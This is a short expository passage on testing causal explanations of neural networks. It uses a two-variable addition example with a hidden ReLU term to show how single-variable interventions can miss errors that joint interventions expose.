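Something similar can happen with just two variables. Let P copy A and let Q copy B, where A and B are each 0 or 1, and suppose that a network returns P + Q + 5W, with

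W = ReLU(|P − A| + |Q − B| − 1)

On every ordinary input W is 0, so the network adds A and B correctly. W also stays at 0 if an experimenter changes P or Q alone, so the explanation "store A, store B, then add them" scores 100 per cent for each variable. But if the base is (0, 0) and the experimenter sets both P and Q to 1, W becomes 1 and the network returns 7 instead of 2, an error that testing one variable at a time would never reveal. When the two variables have separate random sources, both change in a quarter of cases, so the score is 75 per cent. Li and colleagues mostly tested explanations with only one intermediate variable. They expect explanations with more variables to be harder to fit because the variables interact and their errors accumulate.
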